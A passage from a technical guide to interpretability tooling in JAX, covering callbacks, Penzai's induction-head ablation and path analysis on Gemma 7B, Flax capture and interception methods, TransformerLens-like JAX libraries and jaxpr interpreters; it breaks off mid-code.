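JAX can also call a Python function while a compiled program runs. A callback is an operation in the compiled program, so unlike a plain `append` it can run on every call and receive actual numbers:

```python
log = []

@jax.jit
def layer(x):
    hidden = jnp.tanh(x)
    jax.debug.callback(log.append, hidden)
    return 2 * hidden

layer(jnp.ones(3))
jax.effects_barrier()                            # wait for the callback
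log[0] + 1                                       # works
```

The barrier is needed because callbacks can run asynchronously. Without it, the next line might read the list before the activation arrives. `jax.debug.print("hidden: {}", hidden)` is a shorter way to print the activation with a callback.

JAX's *External callbacks* compares three kinds:

| Function | Can return a value to the program | Works under `grad` | Certain to run |
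|---|---|---|---|
| `jax.debug.callback` | no | yes | no |
| `jax.experimental.io_callback` | yes | not on values JAX differentiates | yes |
| `jax.pure_callback` | yes | only with a hand-written derivative rule | no |

None of JAX's callbacks is a good general way to collect activations. According to JAX's documentation, transformations can drop, duplicate or reorder a `debug.callback`. Under `vmap` it runs once per example, so a callback that appends activations to a list adds five separate entries for a batch of five prompts. The option `ordered=True` preserves the order of callbacks but raises an error under transformations that run code in parallel.

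`io_callback` is guaranteed to run, but it raises an error when attribution patching takes gradients through the activations it exports. `pure_callback` is for functions without side effects, and the compiler may delete the call if nothing uses its result. Since it can return an array, a researcher could use it to run an intervention written in NumPy, but every call would move the activation from the accelerator to the host and back.

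Callbacks can also change the values they measure. JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints* explains that XLA, the compiler JAX uses, normally fuses neighbouring operations and may never store the values between them. Printing such a value forces XLA to store it, which can slow the program and use more memory. XLA may then also fuse the remaining operations differently, which can alter the numerical results. When an intervention's measured effect is very small, the baseline run should contain the same callbacks as the edited run, so that researchers can attribute any difference to the intervention with more confidence.

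## Finding induction heads in Gemma 7B with Penzai

Penzai's tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* uses captured activations, edited copies of the model and named axes in a single experiment. It finds attention heads that help the model continue a repeated string, ablates them, and traces how their output reaches the prediction. The tutorial describes this analysis as exploratory, meant to demonstrate the tools and generate hypotheses rather than to be rigorous or reproduce earlier results exactly. Most of the findings come from one string of digits.

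The notebook has two versions, one for each of Penzai's designs, and both report the same numbers. The first version uses a special `GemmaAttention` class and an input object that bundles the tokens with their positions and an attention mask. The current version uses the general `Attention` class and takes only the tokens, although its text still sometimes mentions `GemmaAttention` and data effects. The code below is slightly shortened from the current version.

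### Prefix matching and copying

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. In an example from *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, the prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", and the likely next word is "Hart". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

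- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random so that the model can predict them only by using the repetition, not its knowledge of language.

In small models, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the token after it. The residual stream at "Hart" then records that "Alex" came before. When the induction head processes the second "Alex", its query matches the key at "Hart". A single-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head needs the earlier head's output.

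Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measure as the improvement in a model's predictions as the prompt gets longer. They have causal evidence for small models without MLP layers, but mostly correlational evidence for large models. An experiment on Gemma 7B therefore has to test whether the heads it finds affect the model's output.

### Scoring 448 heads on a string of digits

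Gemma 7B has 28 blocks with 16 attention heads each. Token IDs chosen uniformly at random tend to confuse it because they do not resemble natural text. The tutorial uses random digits instead, each of which is a separate token:

```python
text = "01976954310149754605" * 2
tokens = jnp.array([vocab.bos_id()] + vocab.EncodeAsIds(text))
token_seq = pz.nx.wrap(tokens).tag("seq")        # 41 tokens
logits = model(token_seq)
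```

The extra token at the start marks the beginning of the text. In the first half of the string, the model gives the correct next digit a probability of about 5 to 10%, roughly the same as guessing among ten digits. After the first four digits of the second half, the probability is about 80 to 100%.

The tutorial captures every attention pattern to find the heads responsible. It inserts a saving layer with its own state variable after each softmax, runs the model once, and stacks the 28 saved arrays along a new axis called "blocks". The tutorial's first version captured the patterns with a temporary mutable object and then with data effects.

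The string has 20 digits, so a head that does prefix matching should attend 19 tokens back in the second half. At the 25th digit, for example, the matching digit is the 5th and the one to copy is the 6th. The score of a head with attention pattern $A$ is its average weight at that distance:

$$s = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{t=21}^{40} A_{t,\,t-19}$$

With named axes, the code for all heads is short:

```python
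offset = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.arange(1, 21)).tag("offset")
diagonal = patterns[{"seq": offset + 20, "kv_seq": offset + 1}]
scores = diagonal.untag("offset").mean()         # blocks 28, heads 16
```

About six of the ten highest-scoring heads attend sharply to the digit that the pattern predicts, while the rest are more diffuse. The candidates include head 0 in block 5, head 15 in block 14, head 13 in block 20, and heads 2 and 5 in block 21, counting from zero.

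Many of these heads also attend weakly to three places in the first half, each just after a pair of digits that happens to repeat. For example, the pair 01 occurs at the start of the string and again at the 11th and 12th digits. At the 12th digit, these heads attend to the 9 that followed the first 01, although the next digit is 4. This is further evidence of prefix matching, since the heads attend to what followed the earlier pair even when it doesn't help predict the next digit.

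Most of the heads don't begin to attend 19 tokens back until one or two digits into the second half. Penzai suggests that some circuit may inhibit them until there is enough evidence of copying, because the string has already contained false repeats. A simpler possible explanation is that the second half doesn't identify a unique place to copy from until its third digit, since the first digit, 0, occurs three times in the first half and the pair 01 occurs twice.

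### Redirecting a head to the first token

The scores measure prefix matching but not copying, so the next step is to ablate the ten highest-scoring heads. Zeroing their attention patterns could produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. When these heads have nothing to copy, they tend to attend to the first token, so the tutorial uses that as the neutral value:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
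class KnockOutAttentionHeads(pz.nn.Layer):
    head_mask: pz.nx.NamedArray                  # 1 keeps a head, 0 ablates it

    def __call__(self, pattern, **side_inputs):
        n = pattern.named_shape["kv_seq"]
        first = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.zeros(n).at[0].set(1.0)).tag("kv_seq")
        return first + self.head_mask * (pattern - first)
```

Write $B$ for a pattern that puts all its weight on the first token and $m$ for a head's entry in the mask. The layer returns

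$$A' = B + m\,(A - B)$$

Each row of $A'$ still sums to one, unlike the zeroed pattern that `ScaleHeads` produced for head 3 in the section on Penzai's layers. With $m = 0$, the head adds the first token's projected value vector to every position. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting that vector, so it is the same for every prompt, and the head's output no longer contains information about the digits.

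A helper function inserts one such layer in each block:

```python
def knock_out_heads(model, mask):                # mask: blocks 28, heads 16
    layers = [KnockOutAttentionHeads(m) for m in list(mask.untag("blocks"))]
    attention = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
    softmaxes = attention.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
    dummies = softmaxes.insert_after("dummy", and_select=True)
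    return dummies.set_sequence(layers)
```

The function first inserts a dummy value after every softmax and selects these values. `set_sequence` then replaces each one with a layer that holds the mask for its block.

Ablating all ten heads severely reduces the model's ability to repeat the string. The tutorial then runs the original and ablated models on other texts. Accuracy also falls on other repeated digit strings, and somewhat on six random words repeated five times. Ablation has very little effect on a list of countries and their capitals, or on a passage that repeats the sentence "The west palace gate has fallen".

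Penzai concludes that the model uses a different mechanism for these two texts. The palace text is more informative because it contains a literal repetition, which an induction head could copy. These heads therefore seem necessary for repeating random digits but not for repetition in general.

The tutorial does not ablate ten other heads for comparison, so some of the damage could be what ablating any ten heads would cause. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduces in-context learning much more than ablating the same share of random heads. The tutorial's ten heads are about 2% of Gemma 7B's 448, and the same check would be easy to add with another mask.

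### Gradients with respect to the mask

To find out which of the ten heads matter, a researcher could ablate them one at a time. The tutorial instead differentiates with respect to the mask, which gives an estimate for all 448 heads from one forward and one backward pass:

```python
def score(mask, model, tokens, loss_mask):
    logits = knock_out_heads(model, mask)(tokens)
    logp = pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.log_softmax)(
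        logits.untag("vocabulary")).tag("vocabulary")
    target = tokens[{"seq": pz.slice[1:]}]
    correct = logp[{"seq": pz.slice[:-1]}][{"vocabulary": target}]
    counted = pz.nx.nmap(jnp.where)(loss_mask, correct, 0.0)
    return jnp.mean(counted.untag("seq").unwrap())

intact = pz.nx.ones({"blocks": 28, "heads": 16})
late = pz.nx.arange("seq", 40) > 21
grads = pz.variable_jit(jax.grad(score))(intact, model, token_seq, late)
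```

The function builds the ablated model, runs it, and averages the log-probability of the correct digit. The mask is its first argument, so `grad` returns an array with an entry for each head. The first version used plain `jax.jit` because its model contained no mutable variables.

The derivative of a head's pattern with respect to its mask entry $m$ is $A - B$. The estimated effect of moving $m$ from 1 to 0 is therefore minus the gradient, which is the attribution patching formula with $B$ as the replacement activation.

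The gradients for the ten heads are small when the model is intact, which seems to contradict the ablation result. The tutorial then takes the gradient again with those ten heads ablated. Restoring a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of head 2 in block 21 now raises the average log-probability by about $1.75\,\varepsilon$. The function counts only the last 18 predictions but divides by all 40, so the average gain per counted digit is higher, about $3.9\,\varepsilon$.

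### Four heads that replace one another

Testing different masks explains the discrepancy. Ablating head 13 in block 20 and heads 1, 2 and 5 in block 21 is enough to stop the model from copying the digits. Restoring any one of these four heads lets the model copy again. They also have the four largest gradients around the ablated model.

A toy formula shows why the gradient around the intact model misses them. Suppose that the model's performance $M$ depends on the mask entries of the four heads as

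$$M = 1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)(1 - m_3)(1 - m_4)$$

$M$ is 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 if all four are ablated. The derivative with respect to $m_1$ is $(1 - m_2)(1 - m_3)(1 - m_4)$, which is 0 when the other heads are intact and 1 when they are ablated. A linear estimate from the intact model therefore predicts that ablating all four has no effect.

Gemma 7B is unlikely to follow this formula exactly, but Penzai cites a warning from Neel Nanda about the same problem. He warns that linear estimates can mislead when a model has backup heads, which take over after others are ablated. In the toy formula, ablating one head at a time also misses the backup heads, since the other three keep $M$ at 1. A researcher has to ablate heads in groups. There are about 1.7 billion ways to choose four heads from all 448, but only 210 ways to choose four from ten candidates.

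The heads with the second- and third-highest attention scores are not among the four, so a high score did not make a head essential. Penzai does not establish what the induction heads in blocks 5 and 14 contribute. According to its summary, preserving at least one head from blocks 20 and 21 is necessary and sufficient for confident copying. The sufficiency claim assumes that the rest of the model is intact, including the earlier heads whose output an induction head may need.

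The redundancy is weaker in a smaller model. In Penzai's version of the tutorial for Gemma 2B, which has 18 blocks of 8 heads, ablating three heads brings digit prediction close to chance. Restoring one of them recovers copying only at some positions in the string.

### Several runs on one "worlds" axis

The four heads could raise the correct digit's logit directly, through what they add to the residual stream, or indirectly, through later layers that use their output. To separate the two paths, the tutorial runs several versions of the computation as a batch along a named axis called "worlds".

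Two inserted layers make the worlds differ. `KnockOutAttentionHeads` takes a mask with a "worlds" axis, so it can ablate heads in some worlds only. `RewireComputationPaths` copies activations between worlds. It computes

$$x'_w = \sum_u R_{wu}\, x_u$$

where $x_u$ is the activation in world $u$ and the matrix $R$ determines which world each one reads from. The tutorial inserts this layer at the start of every `Residual`, before the normalization. It thus changes what a layer reads without changing the stream to which the layer adds its output.

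The main comparison uses four worlds with the same input:

| World | Its layers read from | The four heads |
|---|---|---|
| `original` | `original` | intact |
| `original_ablate_direct` | `original` | ablated |
| `ablated_restore_direct` | `fully_ablated` | intact |
| `fully_ablated` | `fully_ablated` | ablated |

In `original_ablate_direct`, every layer reads the stream of the intact model, so no later layer responds to the ablation. Let $x_l$ be the stream in `original` before layer $l$, $F_l$ the layer's output, and $\tilde{F}_l$ its output with the four heads ablated. After the last layer, the stream in `original_ablate_direct` is

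$$x_0 + \sum_l \tilde{F}_l(x_l)$$

The corresponding sum in `original` has $F_l$ in place of $\tilde{F}_l$. The two sums differ only in the attention layers of blocks 20 and 21, so subtracting one from the other isolates what the four heads contribute directly.

The model predicts the digits accurately with either path alone. To compare the paths, the tutorial measures the logit of the correct digit relative to the average logit of all ten digits. Removing the direct path lowers this number by a similar but not equal amount when the indirect path is intact and when it is removed, so the two effects are not fully independent. The indirect path has the larger effect.

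Penzai gives two likely reasons for the mismatch. The final normalization is nonlinear, and the head in block 20 can affect the heads in block 21. A signal that passes between them uses both paths, so cutting either one blocks it.

### Replacing MLP layers with linear approximations

The indirect path includes later attention heads and MLP layers. To measure them separately, the tutorial starts from the fully ablated model and restores one type of path at a time, with a world for each step. It divides the MLP's effect into a linear and a nonlinear part by approximating each MLP layer $f$ around its input $a$ in the ablated world:

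$$f(b) \approx f(a) + J_f(a)\,(b - a)$$

Here $b$ is the input after restoring some of the paths, and $J_f(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $a$. The layer `LinearizeAndAdjust` contains the original MLP and two rewiring layers that supply $a$ and $b$. For ordinary arrays, its main step is:

```python
a = self.linearize_around(x)
b = self.evaluate_at(x)
f_a, change = jax.jvp(self.target, (a,), (b - a,))
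return f_a + change
```

`jax.jvp` returns a function's value and its derivative in a given direction without building the full Jacobian matrix, which would have more than 9 million entries for each token's 3,072-dimensional vector. In worlds where $a$ and $b$ are the same, the correction is zero and the layer returns the MLP's exact output.

The average relative logit in the second half changes as follows:

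| Path restored | Change |
|---|---|
| from the four heads directly to the output | +1.5 |
| through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
| through their queries and keys | −0.9 |
| through the linear part of the MLP layers | +3.7 |
| through the nonlinear part of the MLP layers | −1.7 |

The changes sum to about 3.7, including 1.5 from the direct path. The two attention steps nearly cancel each other out, and the two MLP steps together add 2.0. The Penzai paper interprets this as later layers amplifying the copied digit and then dampening the result, perhaps to compensate for four heads doing the same job.

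These numbers depend on the order of the steps. A signal that passes through a later attention head and then an MLP layer appears only when the MLP path is open, so the table includes it in the MLP effect. The tutorial also linearizes the final normalization in every world, so even the fully restored world does not exactly reproduce the model's ordinary logits.

### Changing what the model copies

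The "worlds" axis also works for activation patching, with a different input in each world. The tutorial runs the model on the repeated string but replaces the value vectors of the four heads with those from a string that does not repeat. In the second half, the model confidently predicts digits from the first half of the other string. Those digits could have reached it only through the patched values. This is the clearest evidence that the four heads copy, which could not be established from the attention scores.

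In the reverse experiment, the model runs on the non-repeating string with the four heads' attention patterns from the repeated one, but it does not start copying confidently. Subtracting the results of the unpatched run reveals only a faint trace of copying. The plot's label refers to log-probabilities, but the code applies an ordinary softmax, so the plotted differences are in probability. Patching both the patterns and the values does not produce copying either.

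Penzai infers that another part of the model detects whether the text is repeating, and that when the text is not repeating, later MLP layers suppress the heads' output or at least fail to amplify it. The failed patches are consistent with this, but they do not locate such a detector. The patches may also have left out something that other heads contribute on the repeated string. Penzai suggests a further experiment to find the smallest set of activations that makes the model copy from the non-repeating string.

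### The same ablation in TransformerLens

TransformerLens has a hook point on every attention pattern, so the ablation does not require a new layer:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gemma-7b")
mask = torch.ones(28, 16, device=model.cfg.device)
mask[20, 13] = 0
mask[21, [1, 2, 5]] = 0
mask.requires_grad_()

def knock_out(pattern, hook):                    # [prompt, head, query, key]
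    first = torch.zeros_like(pattern)
    first[..., 0] = 1
    m = mask[hook.layer()].view(-1, 1, 1)
    return first + m * (pattern - first)

is_pattern = lambda name: name.endswith("hook_pattern")
logits = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[(is_pattern, knock_out)])
```

For a single ablation, this is simpler than the Penzai version because one function works for all 28 blocks and the user does not need to insert placeholders or split the mask. An even shorter example in TransformerLens' documentation ablates one head by setting its slice of an activation to zero. The call to `view` does the reshaping that Penzai avoids by using named axes.

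Gradients with respect to the mask are about equally easy to compute in both libraries. After computing a score from `logits`, the user calls `score.backward()` and reads `mask.grad`. `run_with_hooks` has removed the hooks by then, but PyTorch recorded their operations during the forward pass, so the gradient is still correct.

Penzai has a clearer advantage in the path analysis, which combines several edits. `knock_out_heads` works on both the original model and the rewired one, and the user can print the result to check it before running it. According to the tutorial, a TransformerLens user might instead cache activations from several runs and use hooks to swap them in. A hook could also copy activations between the entries of a PyTorch batch, so the worlds can run together without an editable tree. The hook would have to change a layer's input without changing the residual stream, which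 is possible only where the model has a suitable hook point.

The linearized MLP is harder to reproduce with hooks, since it replaces a layer's computation and not just its output.

The tutorial also splits Gemma 7B's weights across several accelerators, and the edited models run on them without further changes. Johnson wrote in 2024 that TransformerLens did not support efficient sampling or multi-device computation. Neither limitation matters much for an ablation on a model that fits on one device.

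## Capture points and method interceptors in JAX libraries

The Gemma 7B experiment relied on a version of the model that Penzai's developers had rebuilt from small layers. Many other JAX models exist only as ordinary Flax or Haiku code. An experimenter can access the internals of these models without rebuilding them, either through values that the model's author has marked inside the forward pass or by wrapping module calls from outside. Flax supports both methods, and a few small libraries use marked values to imitate TransformerLens.

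### Storing a value with `sow`

Here is the attention head from the first section as a module in Flax Linen, which keeps parameters in a separate dictionary. The `nn.compact` decorator lets a module create its layers on the lines that use them:

```python
from functools import partial
from flax import linen as nn

class Head(nn.Module):
    d_head: int

    @nn.compact
    def __call__(self, x):                       # x: [tokens, d_model]
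        dense = partial(nn.Dense, use_bias=False)
        q = dense(self.d_head, name="W_Q")(x)
        k = dense(self.d_head, name="W_K")(x)
        v = dense(self.d_head, name="W_V")(x)
        scores = q @ k.T / self.d_head ** 0.5
        pattern = jax.nn.softmax(scores, axis=-1)
        self.sow("intermediates", "pattern", pattern)
        return dense(x.shape[-1], name="W_O")(pattern @ v)

head = Head(d_head=4)
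variables = head.init(jax.random.key(0), x)

@jax.jit
def run(variables, x):
    return head.apply(variables, x, mutable=["intermediates"])

output, state = run(variables, x)
pattern = state["intermediates"]["pattern"][0]
```

`sow` stores the pattern under a name in a collection called "intermediates". When the caller lists that collection as mutable, `apply` returns it with the output. The compiled function therefore returns the pattern as an extra result, and modules higher up need no changes. Otherwise, `sow` does nothing, so the call can stay in the model during training.

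The `[0]` at the end is needed because `sow` appends each value to a tuple, in case a parent calls the same module twice. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* warns against passing stored values back in with the variables, because the tuple would grow and trigger a recompilation on every call. It also says the compiler should remove any stored values that a compiled function does not use. `run` returns the whole collection, so the compiler cannot remove any of them. With a large model, it is better to select the needed activations inside the compiled function.

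Linen can also record the outputs of modules whose authors never called `sow`:

```python
is_dense = lambda module, method: isinstance(module, nn.Dense)
output, state = head.apply(variables, x, capture_intermediates=is_dense)
queries = state["intermediates"]["W_Q"]["__call__"][0]
```

When `capture_intermediates` is set to `True` instead of a filter, Flax stores the result of every module's `__call__` method. The guide uses this setting to check a network for infinite or undefined activations, but calls it the "sledge hammer" approach. The setting records only module outputs, so without the `sow` line it would miss the attention pattern, much as a PyTorch hook does.

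`sow` cannot alter the value it stores. A proposed change to Flax would have let experimenters intervene where `sow` is called by making it return a value for the model to use. According to the current Linen documentation, `sow` still returns only `True` or `False`, indicating whether it stored anything.

### Adding zeros with `perturb`

Attribution patching needs the gradient with respect to an activation, which in plain JAX meant rewriting the head to take the pattern as an argument. `perturb` does this with one line, placed before the call to `sow`:

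```python
pattern = self.perturb("pattern", pattern)
```

When the user initializes the model, Flax creates an array of zeros with the shape of the pattern and puts it in a collection called "perturbations". On later runs, `perturb` adds that array to the pattern. Write $A$ for the pattern, $\delta$ for the added array and $M$ for the metric. The model computes $M(A + \delta)$, so

$$\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial \delta}\right|_{\delta = 0} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

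and $\delta$, unlike $A$, is an argument that JAX can differentiate with respect to. In the code below, `other` is the pattern that `sow` saved from a second input of the same length:

```python
variables = head.init(jax.random.key(0), x)
params, zeros = variables["params"], variables["perturbations"]

def metric(perturbations):
    out = head.apply(
        {"params": params, "perturbations": perturbations}, x)
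    return out[-1, 0] - out[-1, 1]

change = other - pattern
slope = jax.grad(metric)(zeros)["pattern"]
estimate = (slope * change).sum()                # attribution patching
exact = metric({"pattern": change}) - metric(zeros)
```

The last line uses `perturb` for activation patching, which its documentation does not mention. Adding `other - pattern` to the pattern produces `other`, apart from rounding. Adding `-pattern` would ablate the head. For this head, `estimate` and `exact` agree because the output depends linearly on the pattern, but in a full transformer they would usually differ.

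The trick needs care when a researcher patches two places at once. If the first patch changes the activation at the second place, a difference computed from the unpatched run no longer produces the intended value there.

Flax's Linen reference labels `perturb` experimental and recommends it only for debugging gradients, because the zeros take up memory. The zeros for the attention patterns of all 448 heads in Gemma 7B on a 1,000-token prompt would take up about 1.8 GB in 32-bit precision (448 million numbers). The zeros must also match the activation's shape, so a longer prompt needs a new set. If the user leaves the collection out of the call, `perturb` returns its input unchanged.

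### The same tools in NNX

Flax's newer system, NNX, has both methods, but they work inside a wrapper called `nnx.capture`. With `perturb` and `sow` in an NNX version of the head, the gradient takes two runs:

```python
# In the module, sow takes a type where Linen takes a name:
# self.sow(nnx.Intermediate, "pattern", pattern)

_, zeros = nnx.capture(model, nnx.Perturbation)(x)

def metric(model, perturbations, x):
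    run = nnx.capture(model, nnx.Intermediate, init=perturbations)
    out, saved = run(x)
    return out[-1, 0] - out[-1, 1], saved

slopes, saved = nnx.grad(metric, argnums=1, has_aux=True)(model, zeros, x)
```

The first run creates the zeros. The second adds them to the pattern, and `nnx.grad` returns the gradient and any values the model stored. According to Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* for NNX, the first run must use the same batch structure as the second under `vmap`.

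NNX models are mutable, so `nnx.capture` can attach a temporary buffer to every module, run the model, collect the contents and delete the buffers. Calling `sow` or `perturb` outside this wrapper stores the values on the model itself, a practice that the Flax source code marks as deprecated (Flax, 2024).

The code deletes the buffers only after a successful run, so a run that fails partway leaves them on the model until the next capture. Leftover zeros are harmless, but if the researcher was using `perturb` to patch an activation, later ordinary calls to the model would still apply the patch, as they would with a forgotten PyTorch hook.

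To record module outputs, users pass `method_outputs=nnx.Intermediate` to `nnx.capture`. This stores the results of all public methods, whereas Linen by default stores only those of `__call__`. To do this, Flax temporarily wraps the methods that each module's class defines. It skips inherited methods, so a custom layer that subclasses `nnx.Linear` without redefining `__call__` may be missing from the record.

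| Task | Linen | NNX |
|---|---|---|
| Store a marked value | `sow`, with a mutable collection | `sow`, inside `nnx.capture` |
| Record module outputs | `capture_intermediates` | `method_outputs` |
| Get the gradient at an activation | `perturb` | `perturb`, inside `nnx.capture` |
| Change a module's behaviour from outside | `nn.intercept_methods` | assign a new submodule |

### Wrapping every module call

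A method interceptor is a function that Flax Linen calls in place of a module's method. It receives the original method, the arguments and a context object that identifies the module. It can change the arguments or the result and, unlike a PyTorch forward hook, it can also skip the method.

Interceptors work on module methods, so the softmax in `Head` is out of their reach. The model's author can fix this with an identity module, as in TransformerLens:

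```python
class HookPoint(nn.Module):
    def __call__(self, x):
        return x

# in Head, after the softmax:
# pattern = HookPoint(name="hook_pattern")(pattern)

def ablate(next_fun, args, kwargs, context):
    output = next_fun(*args, **kwargs)
    if context.module.name == "hook_pattern":
        return jnp.zeros_like(output)
    return output

with nn.intercept_methods(ablate):
    head.apply({"params": params}, x)            # all zeros
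head.apply({"params": params}, x)                # the ordinary output
```

`HookPoint` has no parameters, so existing weights still fit the model. In a transformer, `ablate` would affect the hook point in every block. To pick one block, the interceptor can test `context.module.path`, which gives the module's position in the model. If `with` statements are nested, their interceptors run from the outermost inwards, and any of them can bypass the rest by calling `context.orig_method`.

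Haiku, an older JAX library from Google DeepMind, turns functions that use its modules into pure functions with `hk.transform`. It has a context manager called `hk.intercept_methods`, whose interceptors take the same four arguments.

Google's Gemma library for Flax uses interceptors for fine-tuning. Its `ModuleInterceptor` replaces each dense layer with a LoRA version while a `with` block is active. Penzai has a tool that records a Flax module's calls to its submodules and turns each call into a layer that researchers can patch. Researchers get a partial tree of layers without rewriting the model, but the arithmetic between the calls remains ordinary code.

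The Flax team says in its explanation of why it built NNX that interceptors are the only generic way to patch methods in Linen, but are "not very ergonomic". In NNX, it recommends looping over the modules and assigning replacements.

### What happens when the context changes after compilation

People often say that hooks are hard to combine with JAX. Interceptors make it possible to test this, since they do much the same job as hooks. The result depends on whether the `with` statement is inside or outside the compiled function. This code puts it outside:

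```python
def forward(params, x):
    return head.apply({"params": params}, x)

run = jax.jit(forward)

run(params, x)                                   # ordinary output
with nn.intercept_methods(ablate):
    run(params, x)                               # ordinary output!
    run(params, longer_x)                        # all zeros
run(params, longer_x)                            # still all zeros
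```

The first call compiles `forward` without the interceptor. The second has an input of the same shape, so it reuses that program and `ablate` never runs. The longer input in the third call forces a new trace while the interceptor is active, so the interceptor's zeros become part of the program for that length. Leaving the `with` block doesn't change a program that JAX has already compiled, so the fourth call returns zeros too.

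JAX cannot detect the change because it chooses a compiled program based on the function and its arguments. Flax keeps active interceptors on a separate global stack for each thread and does not pass them to `forward` as an argument.

An experimenter who tests prompts of many lengths could thus get a mixture of ablated and ordinary results without seeing an error, depending on which context was active when each length was first run. The average effect would look like a weaker version of the real one.

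Moving the `with` statement inside the function solves the problem:

```python
@jax.jit
def scaled(params, x, scale):
    def intervene(next_fun, args, kwargs, context):
        output = next_fun(*args, **kwargs)
        if context.module.name == "hook_pattern":
            output = scale * output
        return output

    with nn.intercept_methods(intervene):
        return forward(params, x)
```

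The interceptor is now active whenever JAX traces `scaled`, and only then. The intervention's strength is an argument, so a single compiled program can ablate the head with `scale=0.0` or leave it unchanged with `scale=1.0`. `jax.grad` can also differentiate with respect to `scale`.

The same approach works for reading. The function can create an empty dictionary, let the interceptor fill it, and return it with the output.

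The claim about hooks is too broad. A wrapper can change a computation while JAX traces it, and JAX compiles the changed computation like any other. Switching hooks on and off, as PyTorch users normally do, fails only once the function is already compiled.

To shorten compilation, some large models store the weights of all blocks in stacked arrays and use a loop such as `nn.scan`, which traces one block and repeats it. An interceptor then runs once for all the blocks, and the module path does not distinguish the sixth block from the seventh. To target one block, the researcher has to give the loop a separate value for each block, such as a mask entry, which usually requires editing the model.

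### TransformerLens-like libraries in JAX

Another option is to write transformers with hook points from the start. XLens takes its class and activation names from TransformerLens:

```python
from xlens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B")
name = "blocks.0.hook_attn_out"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(**inputs, hook_names=[name])
```

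The caller passes the names of the wanted activations with each run, and the method returns them in a cache alongside the logits, so no hook has to stay on the model between runs. According to the project's page, outputs are consistent with Hugging Face's and activations can be modified as well as read, but the page's one example only reads them. The page, which describes version 0.1.1, also says that some features are still in development and "may not yet be fully functional". A researcher should therefore test an intervention on a case with a known answer before relying on it.

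IRTK, the Interpretability Research Toolkit, builds its models from immutable Equinox modules. Each `__call__` method takes a `HookState`, an object that carries interventions through the model and collects activations. The library already passes this object through every layer, so users don't have to write that code themselves. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and a cache.

`HookState` is a plain Python object, not a pytree, so JAX cannot flatten it and pass it into a compiled function as an ordinary argument. It must be created inside the function, which then has to return the collected activations. The modules process one example at a time, and users apply `vmap` for a batch.

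IRTK lists far more features than XLens's page does, including over 170 analysis modules, more than 4,000 tests, and support for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Llama and Mistral models. But its author describes it as "initially vibe-coded by Opus", meaning that an AI model wrote much of the first version, and warns that users' results may vary. The tests are only modest reassurance, since a model that gets a method wrong can put the same mistake in both the code and its test. Comparing IRTK's logits with Hugging Face's would check the forward pass. Patching in the whole residual stream from another run after one block would be a good test of interventions, since the output should then match that run's.

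For a small model of one's own, the same idea fits into a decorator. jaxray, another early-stage library, has the author mark activations with a function called `_save`:

```python
from jaxray import intercept

@intercept
def mlp(params, x, _save):
    hidden = _save("hidden", jax.nn.relu(x @ params["in"]))
    return hidden @ params["out"]

@jax.jit
def patched(params, x, replacement):
    return mlp(params, x, cache={"hidden"},
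               patch={"hidden": lambda h: replacement})
```

Unlike Flax's `sow`, `_save` returns a value that the model then uses, so the same marked line can be used for both reading and patching. jaxray's documentation criticizes Penzai for requiring users to learn new concepts and for working poorly with existing Flax and Haiku models. The first criticism is fair, but the one about compatibility leaves out Penzai's tool for converting Flax modules, although that tool provides only part of what a model rebuilt in Penzai offers.

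The mlux library is for models in MLX, Apple's array framework for its own chips. It wraps the modules of an existing model, so users don't have to reimplement the architecture. As with `capture_intermediates`, wrapping a module gives access to its inputs and outputs. An attention pattern is computed inside the attention module, so users have to either recompute it from the queries and keys or replace the module with one that exposes it.

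## Traced graphs and rewritten source code

Hook points, `sow` calls and Penzai's small layers all require someone to prepare the model's code in advance. An experimenter can instead take ordinary model code that is already written and treat it as data. Tracing tools run the code once and record its operations as a graph. NNsight, a PyTorch library, can rewrite the source code of a module's forward pass so that the experimenter can intervene between two of its steps.

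### Reading a jaxpr

JAX records a function's operations in a jaxpr whenever it compiles the function, and `jax.make_jaxpr` returns this record without compiling anything. The function below computes attention from existing queries, keys and values:

```python
def attend(q, k, v):                             # each [5, 4]
    scores = q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    weights = jnp.exp(scores)
    pattern = weights / weights.sum(axis=-1, keepdims=True)
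    return pattern @ v

closed = jax.make_jaxpr(attend)(q, k, v)
```

Without the settings of each operation, the jaxpr looks like this:

```
{ lambda ; a:f32[5,4] b:f32[5,4] c:f32[5,4]. let
    d:f32[4,5] = transpose b
    e:f32[5,5] = dot_general a d
    f:f32[5,5] = div e 2.0:f32[]
    g:f32[5,5] = exp f
    h:f32[5]   = reduce_sum g
    i:f32[5,1] = broadcast_in_dim h
    j:f32[5,5] = div g i
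    k:f32[5,4] = dot_general j c
  in (k,) }
```

The first line lists the inputs with their types and shapes. Each line after `let` is an equation that applies one primitive operation to earlier variables and gives the result a new letter. The last line lists the outputs.

The attention pattern is `j`. JAX assigns letters in order and does not keep Python's variable names, so `k` is the output here and the keys are `b`. Python evaluated the expression `k.shape[-1] ** 0.5` during tracing, so it appears as the number 2.0. JAX also drops parameter names when it flattens pytrees, so a dictionary of weights would appear as extra letters among the inputs.

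### An interpreter that replaces one value

A jaxpr is an ordinary Python object with a list of equations, so a short loop can run it. JAX's *Writing custom Jaxpr interpreters in JAX* gives such a loop. This version adds two lines that change the result of one equation:

```python
from jax.extend import core

def run_with_patch(closed, args, site, patch):
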